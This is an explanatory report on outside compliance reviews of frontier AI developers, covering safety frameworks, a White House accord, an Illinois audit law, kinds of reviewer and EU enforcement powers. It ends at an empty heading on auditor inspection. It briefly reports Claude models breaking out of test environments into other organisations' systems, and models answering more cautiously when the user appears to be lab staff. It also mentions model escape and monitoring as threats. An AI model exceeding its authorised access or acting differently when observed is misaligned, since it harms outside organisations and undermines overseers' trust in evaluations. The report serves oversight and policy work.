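# Third-Party Compliance Reviews of AI Companies: Who Could Do Them, What They Need to See, and Who Learns the Result

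## What a compliance review checks and who now requires one

In a third-party compliance review, an outside person or body checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) company follows its own safety rules or a law. These reviews mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Banks, airlines, oil companies and nuclear operators already undergo similar reviews. There was hardly any practical guidance on reviewing AI companies until May 2025, when *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) set out who might do the work and how. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026.

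### Promises that few people can check

A safety framework is a company's written rules for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. By May 2025 twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The frameworks address catastrophic risks: help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and a model that its developer can no longer control.

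A typical framework centres on a sequence of tests and decisions, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes in a report on outside assessment. The company sets thresholds in advance, such as a model being able to give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. Staff test new models against these thresholds. If a model crosses one, the company has to add safeguards and test whether they work. Then someone decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training the model or to release it. The framework also has more ordinary rules about who may access the model weights (the numbers learned in training, which give anyone who copies them the model itself), who responds to an incident, who inside the company is responsible for all of this, and when the framework itself has to change.

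Outsiders can't tell from a company's published rules whether anyone follows them, because the evidence is in access logs, test records, internal messages and the memories of staff. Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the people who implement a framework and practically everyone else. That includes customers, governments and rival developers, but also the company's own senior managers, directors and employees on other projects. A director knows what managers choose to report, and an engineer who builds products has no particular reason to see the records of the team that tests for biological risk, so both end up relying on the word of the people whose conduct is in question.

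To replace that word with evidence, a reviewer needs something testable. "We protect our model weights" is too vague to test, so reviewers usually look for controls, the specific policies, steps or technical measures that carry out a commitment. For example, a hypothetical developer's framework requires two approvers for every grant of access to its model weights. Staff made 1,200 such grants in the year, and a reviewer who samples 59 of them finds 3 with no second approver.

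### Adequacy reviews, model evaluations and audits

That finding does not depend on whether the rule should require three approvers instead of two. An adequacy review covers the merit of the rules and assesses whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it fully.

A company can pass a compliance review and still fail an adequacy review. Suppose its framework requires a full round of tests before any model goes on sale but doesn't cover models that only its own staff use. The company runs every test on time and keeps perfect records, so a compliance reviewer passes it. But an untested model has spent months writing code on the company's own systems, where it could do a great deal of damage if it escaped its controls, so an adequacy reviewer fails the company. This gap is realistic, and the Illinois law requires frameworks to cover internal use.

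A company that expects only a compliance review has a reason to promise little, because modest promises are easy to keep. A clean result is therefore more informative to a reader who has also looked at what the company promised.

A model evaluation examines the model, while a compliance review examines the company. Specialist bodies such as METR and Apollo Research, here called evaluation organisations, test what AI models can do and how safely they behave. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors may confirm the developer's own tests, use their own methods (including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards), or provide expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum's report explicitly excludes regulatory compliance assessments. If an evaluator found that a model can write working malware, that result would not show whether the company ran the tests it had promised, or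 whether anyone with the power to stop a release read the results.

The two kinds of work overlap. If a framework promises outside testing, a compliance reviewer will want proof that the testing happened. In what the Forum calls holistic review, an assessor reads the developer's case that a model is safe. The Forum concedes that these documents describe intended designs and give only limited insight into how the safeguards work in practice. A good compliance review looks for evidence of how they work in practice.

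"Audit" is the least consistently used of these terms. Homewood and colleagues use "review" for a check against standards that a company has mostly imposed on itself, and note that "compliance audit" typically refers to legal obligations. Audits also tend to follow more formal procedures and to give more assurance, which is the degree of confidence that a review justifies in its conclusion. Politicians and companies do not follow this usage. The White House accord refers to an "external auditor" although no law backs the accord. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for any work by outsiders who assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI models or systems. Because the label is a poor guide to what the work involves, anyone commissioning it has to specify what the reviewer will examine and against which standard.

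### What the reviews are supposed to achieve

Every compliance review involves the company, the reviewer, and the people who rely on the result. Those people range from regulators and customers to the company's own board, and they usually neither choose the reviewer nor pay for the work.

Homewood and colleagues claim three benefits. The first is that companies will follow their frameworks more closely. Earlier research on auditing found that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that they become more accountable to colleagues and managers. An outsider may also notice lapses that insiders have stopped seeing, and staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from upper management. All this evidence comes from other settings, and the paper says that reviews "likely" increase compliance. That seems a reasonable bet, but the size of the effect at an AI company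 is unknown.

The second benefit is assurance for outsiders, who might doubt a report from the company's internal team even if that team ran the same checks. These outsiders include governments, the public and rival companies. Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already deployed, so proof that a competitor is keeping its safeguards in place could ease the pressure to release an untested model. This only works if rivals learn the result and believe it. Businesses that build products on another company's model also benefit, since they often know little about that model.

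The third benefit goes to boards and senior managers, who would normally receive a detailed report and could use it to close gaps, such as missing approvals they had not known about. Bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of that company's board, or Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council could do the same. Other employees might read a lightly redacted version under a non-disclosure agreement. This is the easiest of the three claimed benefits to believe, because it does not depend on publication or on outsiders' trust.

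The paper also describes the downsides of a review, which are the risk of leaks, the fees and staff time, and the false sense of security that an inaccurate review could create. METR, one of the organisations behind the paper, is also on its list of possible reviewers, so it may have an interest in the case for hiring them.

### Pledges by single companies

The earliest commitments were voluntary. Homewood and colleagues reported that, as of May 2025, Anthropic and the technology group G42 had each committed to commissioning third-party reviews of compliance with their frameworks. A company can change such a commitment when it revises its framework, so anyone relying on one needs to check the version in force. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 also included reviews of internal accountability and governance, and the third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose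 AI recommended that companies assess whether they would adhere to their frameworks.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026). Chief executives Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) signed for their companies, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. Later statements list SpaceX instead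 of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

Each company committed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes what is wrong.
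3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether those controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams that run the controls, receives their reports and those of the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company remedies any problems.

The clause about hacking followed recent incidents in AI testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in their own testing.

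The third layer closely resembles a compliance review, except that the auditor checks the company against whatever controls it has built, and the reported terms do not tie those controls to a published safety framework. The terms also do not specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what the auditor may see, or whether anyone outside the company will read the findings. The signers said the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the only recipient of reports that the accord names is a committee of the company's own board.

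Nothing compels the companies to comply with the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the administration had announced no means of enforcing it. Trump told reporters, "They understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signers wrote that it may in time make sense to codify the steps in law, and that they would take them regardless. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, answered that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

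The accord had no dates until December 3, 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The White House published the result that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Set up the internal team that monitors model safety |
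| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before any audit has begun. The order is also odd, because the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards and will have little to audit against until they exist. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

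The wording of the auditor's task has also changed. Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether controls operate as intended. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Read literally, that is a different task, closer to the work of an evaluation organisation, though the change may just be loose drafting. An accounting firm could do a fair part of the first task but would struggle with the second, so a company choosing its auditor this month has a practical reason to ask which one the White House meant.

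### The Illinois Act

Illinois has gone further and legally requires audits. The main duties in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538, signed July 6, 2026) apply to any company that meets two criteria.

The first test is computing power. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would take almost four months to reach that number. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer that builds on an existing model must also count the computing used to train that model. The second test is revenue. The company and its affiliates must together have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar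 year. A company that meets both tests is a "large frontier developer". One that meets only the computing test has lighter duties, such as publishing a transparency report with each new model, and needs no audit.

From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the Act's name for a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of third parties, the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents, and risks from internal use. It focuses on catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include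 expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The audit duty starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Every year the company must retain a third party to audit its compliance with the framework section of the Act. That section requires the company to comply with its own framework, so the audit also covers commitments that the company wrote for itself and that were once voluntary. The audit mostly does not cover whether the framework is adequate. The company has to describe its thresholds, but the Act does not set them, so a developer with lenient thresholds could get a clean report.

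The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviation. Neither phrase is in the Act's list of definitions, so an auditor who found 3 of 59 approvals missing would have to judge whether that was a material deviation. The Act also forbids large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Other provisions govern who may audit, what the auditor may see and what the company must publish. California has its own laws, which mainly concern the accreditation of reviewers.

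The accord and the Act overlap less than their shared terms suggest. The accord already applies to six named companies, but it provides for no penalties or published results. The Act applies to any developer that crosses its two thresholds, but the first audit under it is more than a year away, and a federal rule may displace it before then. A developer can satisfy the Illinois requirements by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal text must contain incident-reporting standards and require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the Act. The accord seems unlikely to qualify because none of its four layers contains reporting rules.

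Congress has not passed an alternative. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act and OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework appeared in the same week of June 2026. Duball reported that by the end of September, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation.

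## Choosing among private reviewers

The White House accord leaves the choice of auditor to each company, so a developer looking for one this month could hire an accounting firm, a law firm or a nonprofit that tests models. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of private reviewer and rated each kind High, Medium or Low on five criteria:

| Kind of firm | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviewing | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
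|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accountants | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Evaluation organisations | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consultancies | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The paper's ratings are judgements of whole categories, made in May 2025. A particular firm can be much better or worse than its row suggests, and a few firms have changed considerably since then.

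### What each kind of firm can offer

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) audited every company in the S&P 500 share index in 2017. They already check whether companies comply with laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act and with their own internal standards, which is very similar to reviewing an AI company's compliance. They also have long experience keeping secrets for bank and defence clients. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that collusion and fraud are less likely at these firms than at others.

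The Big Four lack knowledge of frontier AI. Each has a responsible-AI team, but those teams don't usually work on the most capable models. The quality of a Big Four audit also depends on the partner in charge, and there may not yet be a partner with long experience of AI governance. These firms also may not want the work, because a handful of AI developers is a small market for them and a disaster at a company they had just passed would damage their reputation.

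Checking the hypothetical developer's 1,200 grants of access to its model weights would be familiar work for an accounting firm. Its staff would draw the sample of 59, look for two approvers on each grant, and find the 3 that have only one. They would have more trouble checking a promise to test properly whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. They could confirm that the tests took place and that the right manager signed the results, but they probably couldn't confirm that the tests were any good.

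Test results can mislead in ways that paperwork won't reveal. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. A model may therefore look a little safer when a company's own staff test it than when outsiders do.

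Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research are the people most likely to spot this. They have also worked with frontier developers before and have probably settled the awkward questions about security and cost, and rival developers may trust their results for the same reason. But they are small, and in May 2025 they had no experience of compliance reviews. Because they work only on AI, they also can't draw on how banks or airlines handle similar checks. (METR's part in writing the paper is a reason to be a bit careful with the High for reputation.)

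Consultancies such as McKinsey, BCG and Accenture are weak candidates. They know risk management and can keep secrets, but most don't sell structured compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues conclude that they can handle sensitive work as well as the Big Four, but "without additional advantages".

Security audit firms, such as NCC Group, IOActive and Mandiant, break into their clients' systems to find weaknesses. In the weights example, they could check whether anyone can bypass the approval system and reach the weights without a grant. An accountant might miss such a route, and its existence would make even tidy approval records much less reassuring. These firms have less experience of governance, such as who has the authority to stop a release. Google owns Mandiant, so Mandiant could not review Google as a third party.

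AI audit firms, such as BABL AI and Holistic AI, are good at turning an abstract policy into steps that someone can check, which many safety frameworks need. But their usual clients use AI models rather than train them. A typical job is to check a company against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or against New York City's law on bias in hiring software. Because those clients don't need much security, the firms have built only modest protections, and a frontier developer would hesitate to show them much.

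Law firms are experienced in internal investigations, especially interviews. If the 3 approvals were missing because a manager had told people to skip the rule, a law firm might be the best of the six at finding that out. Legal privilege may also protect what the firm learns. But even law firms that specialise in AI governance probably can't judge frontier models, and they rarely see sensitive details of their clients' computer systems or turn a policy into testable controls.

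### Turning the ratings into a choice

A buyer can score High as 3, Medium as 2 and Low as 1, then add up each row. Homewood and colleagues don't calculate such totals. They are only an illustration here, but a useful one, because the buyer has to decide how much each criterion matters. The table below gives the totals when all five criteria count equally, then when AI expertise counts double and triple.

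| Kind of firm | Equal weights | AI expertise doubled | AI expertise tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accountants | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Evaluation organisations | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Security audit firms | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Consultancies | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| AI audit firms | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Law firms | 9 | 10 | 11 |

If *w* is the weight on AI expertise, the Big Four score *w* + 12 and evaluation organisations score 3*w* + 8. The scores are equal at *w* = 2, and evaluation organisations score higher when *w* is above 2.

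None of the other four types of reviewer can outscore both the Big Four and evaluation organisations, whatever the weights. The Big Four match or beat consultancies, security firms and law firms on every criterion. AI audit firms beat the Big Four on AI expertise and beat evaluation organisations on compliance reviewing. But if Medium counts as halfway between High and Low, their score never exceeds the average of those two rivals' scores, so at best they tie. For a buyer who accepts the ratings and wants a single reviewer, the choice is therefore between the Big Four and evaluation organisations.

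The weight given to AI expertise can reasonably depend on what the framework's commitments require. Equal weights are about right if most of the commitments concern approvals, records and reporting lines, but AI expertise deserves at least double weight if most concern tests of dangerous capabilities.

The most important problem with the totals is that a strength can offset a weakness, even one that should disqualify a reviewer. A reviewer that loses the model weights does more harm than any report could make up for, however good its interviews. Every row of the ratings has at least one Low, so a buyer who required Medium or better on every rating would have to reject all six.

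The numbers are also arbitrary. If High counts as 4 instead of 3, the tie at double weight becomes 18 to 17 in favour of the Big Four. The five criteria leave out price, availability and independence from the company, any of which could decide the choice regardless of the scores.

### Combining firms

No kind of firm is good at everything, so Homewood and colleagues mostly recommend combinations. Their "minimalist" option is a Big Four firm alone, the "more ambitious" option adds an evaluation organisation, and the "comprehensive" option pairs a Big Four firm with domain experts.

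A Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation working together would score 14 points out of 15 if both held the sensitive material. The pair gets the better of the two firms' ratings, which is High, on every criterion except secrets. Medium is fairer there because a thief could target whichever firm has weaker security. The company can reduce this risk somewhat by showing each firm only what its own part of the review requires.

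A company that wants several firms to share a review can sign a separate contract with each, engage a consortium under a single contract, or hire a lead firm that subcontracts to the others. All three options cost more to set up than hiring one firm, and Homewood and colleagues warn that shared responsibility can blur who is accountable for the outcome and make faults harder to correct. The way accountability blurs depends on which structure the company chooses.

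Suppose one of the 3 grants with no second approver gave an engineer access to a new model before its safety tests were finished. Under separate contracts, the accounting firm reports a missing approval and the evaluation organisation reports that the tests ended late. Both reports are accurate, but neither reviewer was hired to connect the two facts. Only the company has both reports, so it writes the overall conclusion about itself.

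A consortium would deliver one report with both facts in it. But its members may disagree about whether the lapse is a material deviation, and would then probably settle on wording that both accept. A reader can't tell which firm is responsible for which sentence, and if the conclusion later proves wrong, each firm can blame the other. The contract can reduce this problem by requiring each member to sign its own part and record any disagreement.

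When a lead firm subcontracts to domain experts, it alone signs the conclusion, which is the clearest arrangement for everyone relying on that conclusion. Big Four firms routinely hire experts this way and may already have suitable subcontractors, which also keeps set-up costs down. But an accounting firm may be unable to judge a subcontractor's work on, say, biological risk, and would then be signing off on work it has to take on trust. The subcontractor also has less control over the final wording and may want the lead firm's business again next year.

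Even so, a lead firm looks like the best of the three for a compliance review, provided the report lists who did what and the specialist can attach its own conclusion. The lead need not be the accountant, since Big Four firms occasionally work as subcontractors. When a framework consists mainly of capability tests, it would make sense for an evaluation organisation to lead and hire accountants to do the sampling.

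### Who has entered the field since 2025

AI companies have hired several outside assessors in the past few months without following the paper's advice. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which covers red-teaming (attacking the models to find their weaknesses), alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that embedded evaluators can verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments. Such verification would amount to a compliance review, but it is not among the tasks listed for Accenture.

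In October Anthropic gave similar access to METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as another evaluator and mentions early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI followed on November 16, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

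*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for Apollo, METR and Goodfire. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards) and intends to test the monitoring systems. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz writes that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", which seems a fair description.

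OpenAI has in effect chosen separate contracts. Each assessor is responsible for its own questions, and none seems to be responsible for judging whether the company's controls work as a whole.

Anthropic and OpenAI have not named any Big Four firm among their assessors. One explanation is that both companies weigh AI expertise very heavily. The more important one is probably that most of the announced work is testing models and monitors, for which an accounting firm would be a strange choice. The announcements hardly mention checks on approvals, incident reports and sign-offs, where the Big Four are strongest.

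Both companies connect these hires with the White House accord. Anthropic recalled its accord pledge to work with "auditors or evaluators" in the same post that announced METR's access. OpenAI presents its programme as meeting its accord commitments, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible. They have a case, since the accord accepts an evaluator. But the December commitment, as The Jerusalem Post quotes it, is to hire "an external auditor", with no exemption for companies that already have evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI may decide that they have already met the December 31 deadline, or they may hire someone else as well.

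### How the 2025 ratings have aged

The rating of Low for compliance reviewing now looks too harsh for METR. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, its staff used internal documents, written answers to their questions and interviews with key employees, which are a compliance reviewer's ordinary methods. METR has since done several more reviews. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a compliance question when a framework attaches duties to that threshold, and here METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic in public.

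METR's work still falls short of a full compliance review, because it covered only one section of a risk report. It was part of a larger study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A medium rating seems fair. It raises METR's total to 12 at equal weights, one point behind the Big Four. With AI expertise counted double, METR leads 15 to 14 instead of tying.

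METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an API key (a credential that lets software use a model) for public models, and later they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The incidents show that people are trying to break into evaluation organisations, but not that METR is worse at protecting secrets than its rivals, who may disclose less. A developer should ask any small reviewer how it would protect secrets from such attacks.

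Accenture's row in the table is also out of date. With Faculty leading the work, a Low rating for AI expertise is no longer plausible, and a Medium would bring the firm's score to 11. The score doesn't account for the business ties between Accenture and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the evaluation and that Accenture has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

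The accounting profession is also moving into AI reviews. Its American professional body, the AICPA, has joined with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, to sell a combined product. Accountants carry out a SOC 2 examination, their standard check of a service company's controls over matters such as security, and technical testers test the AI agent every quarter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a promising step and argues that reviews need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in this view. Homewood and colleagues recommend the same combination, but this product serves businesses that sell AI agents and may not carry over to a company training frontier models.

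### Whether there are enough qualified people

The teams now at work are small. METR has six people inside Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Apollo has a six-person team at OpenAI for four months. If all six companies that signed the accord wanted a team of that size, they would need 36 people in total. Those people could be hard to find, because METR already serves two of the six companies and the work requires an understanding of how frontier developers train and test models. Most people who have that understanding could presumably get a job at one of those developers.

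Six people may also be too few. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role among the developers, because any role without one will go unaudited. Chiodo audits companies for a living, so he has some financial interest in large audit teams. Taken literally, his rule would also make every review enormous. It is too strict for a compliance review, since a competent auditor can count missing approvals without being able to do the engineer's job. The rule is much more convincing for the parts of a framework that require judging a test or a safeguard.

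Training people is currently a bigger constraint than money. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Training takes longer than raising funds, and it is hard to train people for a job that nobody has defined. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), and Anthropic has written much the same.

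Extra staff also wouldn't help much where the company restricts what they can do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If so, the other two couldn't ask an engineer why a grant had only one approver, even if they doubled their teams.

The shortage is therefore worst for the technical parts of a review and fairly mild for the rest. Plenty of people can sample access records, trace an incident report or check that a board committee met, and most work for firms with little knowledge of AI. A developer that gives those tasks to an accounting or security firm can save the few AI specialists for questions only they can answer. Annual audits are due in Illinois from 2028, so the largest developers will be competing for those specialists every year.

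## Government bodies as reviewers

Governments are short of AI specialists too, but unlike private firms, they can legally compel a company to answer questions. A state body can use that power to review a developer directly, to appoint outside experts to do so on its behalf, or to inspect the work of private reviewers.

In the weights example, a state that does its own review sends officials to pick the 59 grants and check each for two approvals. If it appoints a security firm instead, the firm does the same work but reports to the state and relies on the state's powers of access. A state that inspects private reviewers leaves the sampling to the firm the developer hired. State inspectors later read the firm's working papers to see how its staff picked the 59 grants, what they accepted as proof of approval, and how they decided whether 3 gaps were a material deviation.

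### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union can already review developers directly or through experts. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

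A case that goes all the way would run roughly like this:

1. The AI Office requests documents under Article 91 of the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists technical documentation, training data summaries, model reports and other compliance materials. A provider that fails to respond, or sends something incomplete or misleading, risks a fine.
2. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it.
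3. The Commission issues a decision that specifies what access the provider must give, by what technical means and by when.
4. If it is considering a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed.
5. The Commission then imposes a fine or closes the case.

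Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can ask for source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose limits that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This power is valuable because a company that can watch a test may learn what to fix before the next one.

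In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and a first look suggests an infringement.

Under the EU rules, a provider cannot refuse the Commission or withdraw its access halfway through, as it could with a reviewer it admitted by agreement. The rules don't necessarily let a reviewer see more, since Anthropic has agreed to give METR access comparable to an employee's.

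The Commission checks a provider against the AI Act, whereas an auditor in Illinois will also check a developer against the developer's own framework. A missing second approver would matter to the Commission mainly as evidence that the provider was failing a duty under the Act, such as its duty to secure a high-risk model. Article 92 covers access to the model. To get the list of 1,200 grants and their approvals, the Commission would probably have to request documents under a separate article, so a proper compliance review would need both articles.

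### Experts who work for the Commission

The Commission can use outside experts instead of its own staff to do an evaluation. It can publish a call for experts, put suitable applicants on a standing list, and later choose from that list without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the work through public procurement.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and what contracts the expert has had with any provider, including the one under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months. It also assesses the expert's information security, and the expert declares any interests. The provider may object in writing, but the Commission can dismiss an expert because of an objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves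 that the expert is unsuitable. This high bar makes it harder for a provider to stall an evaluation by objecting to whichever expert is appointed.

The rule on contracts could make experienced evaluators harder to appoint. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and Accenture have all recently agreed to work with Anthropic or OpenAI. Those agreements don't disqualify them, since the Commission only has to take contracts into account, but every new embedded assessment leaves fewer experienced evaluators with no recent ties to a provider. Academics on the scientific panel may be easier to appoint, although they are less likely to know how a frontier developer runs its systems day to day.

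### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. More than thirty providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some requests were about the safety of the most advanced models, and others were about copyright and transparency.

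On September 11, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, a European Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a recall as the AI Act's most severe measure. In its next reported step, which was milder, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices.

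The Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation by early December. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a November open letter that urges the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter also complains that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. That description is fair, because the Commission can question the companies and punish false answers but, as far as outsiders can tell, has not yet checked the answers itself.

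Staffing may be part of the reason. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each provider that received a letter, or enough for six teams the size of METR's at Anthropic.

### Government testing by agreement

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests frontier models with the companies' consent. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release (longform.social, *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements almost two years earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests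 models that companies choose to share with it.

These are model evaluations, so they would not reveal the 3 grants with only one approver. An institute reviewing compliance would also need internal records and staff interviews, and a company that has agreed to model testing has not agreed to those.

CAISI's tests can still help a compliance reviewer decide what to examine. Suppose a framework requires stronger security for any model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. The company's tests put a new model below that threshold, and CAISI's tests put it above. The disagreement would give a reviewer a strong reason to look closely at how the company tested the model and who accepted the result. It wouldn't prove a breach, because the company may have run every test it promised.

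### Inspecting the auditors: the PCAOB

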